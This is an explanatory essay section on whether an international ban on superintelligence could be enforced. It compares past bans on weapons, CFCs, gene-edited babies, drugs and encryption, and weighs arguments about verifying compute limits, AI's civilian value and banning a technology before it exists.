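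Nobody has shown that they have cloned a human baby, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018. The gene-editing rule has failed at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV, and a third edited child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The case became public because a journalist found records of the clinical trial online and He then announced the births himself, so a more discreet scientist might have escaped notice. In 2025 at least two American start-ups said they were researching embryo editing.

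These bans have no strong chokepoint, because the editing tools are cheap and many clinics can handle embryos. They have held in large part because the public is revolted by the idea and doctors fear harming a child. Demand is also low, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, and very few people want a clone.

### The features compared

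The table marks which helpful features each case has. "Low value" means few governments or companies stand to gain much by breaking the ban. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Case | Chokepoint | Low value | Cheap substitute | Moral revulsion | Mutual inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | For protected allies | Partly | Yes | Slowed the spread |
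| Chemical weapons | Partly | Mostly | Yes, other weapons | Yes | Yes | Mostly held |
| Biological weapons | No | For nuclear powers | For nuclear powers | Yes | No | One huge violation |
| CFCs | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Held |
| Cloning and gene-edited babies | Weak | Mostly | Often | Yes | No | Mostly held |
| Drugs | Rarely | No | No | Partly | Legal trade only | Widely broken |
| Encryption | No | No | No | No | No | Collapsed |
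| Superintelligence | Yes, for now | No | Disputed | Partly | Proposed | Untested |

Superintelligence has most in common with nuclear weapons. Both could give great power to whoever gets them, and both depend on equipment that few suppliers can make. Drugs and encryption don't depend on such equipment, and AI would depend on it less if training methods improved. The CFC ban is a less reassuring precedent because CFC makers had substitutes to sell, while nobody has a safe product that would earn companies most of the profit they expect from superintelligence.

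Governments could make a ban on superintelligence easier to inspect if they wanted to. Baker thinks verifying an AI agreement might be about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones, provided governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. But the nuclear agreements that let the United States and Russia inspect each other's missiles are no longer a working model, because the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026.

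Hatz warns about other limits of the nuclear comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors can't find them with radiation detectors. Stolen model weights are far more useful to a thief than a stolen bomb design. And AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because negotiators can learn what to avoid from failures such as the Baruch Plan.

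### Technologies that nobody built

People dropped some weapons and machines before a treaty was necessary, so a count of treaties misses them. Maas, who collected the metaphors for AI, has also compiled cases of technological restraint and concludes that many technologies were delayed or abandoned even though people at the time thought they were inevitable. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The superpowers gave up on radiological "death dust" even though an attempt to ban it had failed. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered ended without a bomb.

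People easily overlook such cases because rejected designs end up in archives and are less well known than weapons that armies have used. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when its developers stopped because of politics, cost or fear of the consequences. Suppose that governments and companies consider 100 dangerous technologies, abandon 60 early, and restrain ten of the other 40. Someone who knew only about the 40 would put the success rate at 25 per cent, although 70 of the 100 never came into wide use.

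Some of Maas's 60 examples were probably just bad ideas, so counting them all as restraint would be too generous. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, were heavy, expensive and dangerous to fly over cities. Maas doesn't claim that AI will be easy to restrain. Projects are easier to cancel when they take a long time to yield a profitable product, or when a single institution controls them. But many companies are competing to build AI, and they already sell what they have built.

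Hidden violations make bans look more successful than they were. In 1985 a historian could have listed the biological weapons ban as a success, because the Soviet programme was still secret. Some of today's apparent successes may look worse when archives open.

### Do bans work only on things that nobody wants?

The writer whom the forum post quotes on poison gas argues more generally that armies resist bans on weapons that kill efficiently and accept bans on "weapons that they don't need". Land mines fit this pattern. More than 160 countries joined the treaty against them, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not. In 2025 five countries that border Russia, including Poland and Finland, began leaving the treaty because they feared an invasion and wanted mines again.

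Scharre and Lamberth note that most successful bans have targeted weapons of limited use, but they think it too simple to conclude that states will never give up a valuable one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best counterexample. Nuclear weapons are extremely effective, yet most countries that could build them have not done so. If states never gave up valuable technology, a ban on superintelligence would be hopeless, because many governments expect advanced AI to bring wealth and military power.

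The NPT is only a partial answer because it let the strongest countries keep their bombs. An AI ban would require the United States and China to give up something they are both racing towards. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) replies to pessimists that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But fear of retaliation probably explains that restraint better than the treaty does, since the treaty began 25 years later and restricts possession rather than use. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, also argues, much as Scher does, that building superintelligence would be against any country's interest. Governments that believe this would count superintelligence among the weapons nobody needs.

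### AI has far more civilian value than nerve gas

Governments could destroy their nerve gas without disrupting hospitals or factories, but AI already does useful work throughout the economy. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* lists this and the leading role of private companies among the main differences between AI and early nuclear technology. A ban on AI would stop beneficial uses along with harmful ones. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, replies to Miotti that the same systems that might help someone design a deadly virus could also help develop a vaccine against it.

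Advocates would exempt current AI and specialised systems such as medical ones, much as the NPT permits nuclear power stations. The world would lose less from a ban if such systems could deliver most of the benefits people expect from superintelligence. Sharing a technology for peaceful use can also backfire. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that American efforts to share civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s sometimes helped countries towards a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

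The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers substances with innocent uses. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, so a waterworks can store tonnes of chlorine. A rule about intentions would protect less well against superintelligence, because advocates of a ban fear that a developer could create it by accident. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore forbids activities that bring superintelligence materially closer, whatever the developer intends. It also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

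Dodge and Hochberg think such an agreement would be unverifiable because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, which leaves inspectors nothing to count. They expect China to cheat, as Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War, and would rather the United States cut off its rivals' access to chips and other key inputs. Their argument is strongest against rules on how people use a finished model, but it is weaker against a limit on large training runs. Chips come from only a few suppliers, so if the United States could deny them to China, inspectors could also track them.

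Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing. Kaplan notes that a data centre might be streaming films or processing shopping orders, and compares suspecting every large one to assuming that every speedboat off South America carries drugs. Specialised AI chips narrow the possibilities, but the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one. Scher suggests that inspectors could rerun a sample of a site's declared work elsewhere and check whether the results match, but admits that research on such methods is at an early stage.

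Because AI has civilian value, advocates also have a reason to want a ban that ends once researchers have made AI safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined eight existing treaties, including the NPT, the biological weapons ban and the ozone agreements, and found that none set out criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave before the goal has been reached.

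### Can governments ban something that does not exist?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared regulating superhuman AI now to regulating jet aircraft in the 1920s, before anyone had built a jet engine. A lawmaker then would not have known what to forbid, and might have held back useful aeroplanes without making later jets any safer. Kaplan makes a related argument against Miotti, that no test separates present AI from superintelligence or harmless research from dangerous research, so the only effective ban would stop all advanced research and withdraw today's leading models.

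Governments have banned some things before they existed. A 1997 European convention prohibited heritable changes to the human genome 21 years before He Jiankui announced the first edited babies. Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 agreement against blinding laser weapons, which countries adopted before any army had used them widely. Scharre and Lamberth say it has worked remarkably well. Prototypes already existed, however, and the agreement forbids using and transferring the weapons but not developing them. Lawmakers could also describe an edited baby or a blinding laser precisely, which they can't yet do for superintelligence.

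Advocates would use a compute limit in place of the missing definition. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They acknowledge that if researchers found a way to build AI without large numbers of specialised chips, governments would have to rewrite the AI agreement and would find it much harder to enforce. LeCun's comparison is strongest on this point, because a law based on the engines of 1920 would not have covered jet engines.

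Miotti wants to act early because better algorithms and chips may soon make the necessary equipment too small to monitor. If lawmakers wait for a clear definition, the law could come too late to enforce. LeCun's comparison also assumes that people can learn from early accidents. Engineers made jet travel safer by studying crashes, including those of the Comet, the first jet airliner, in 1954. That approach would not work for superintelligence if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.
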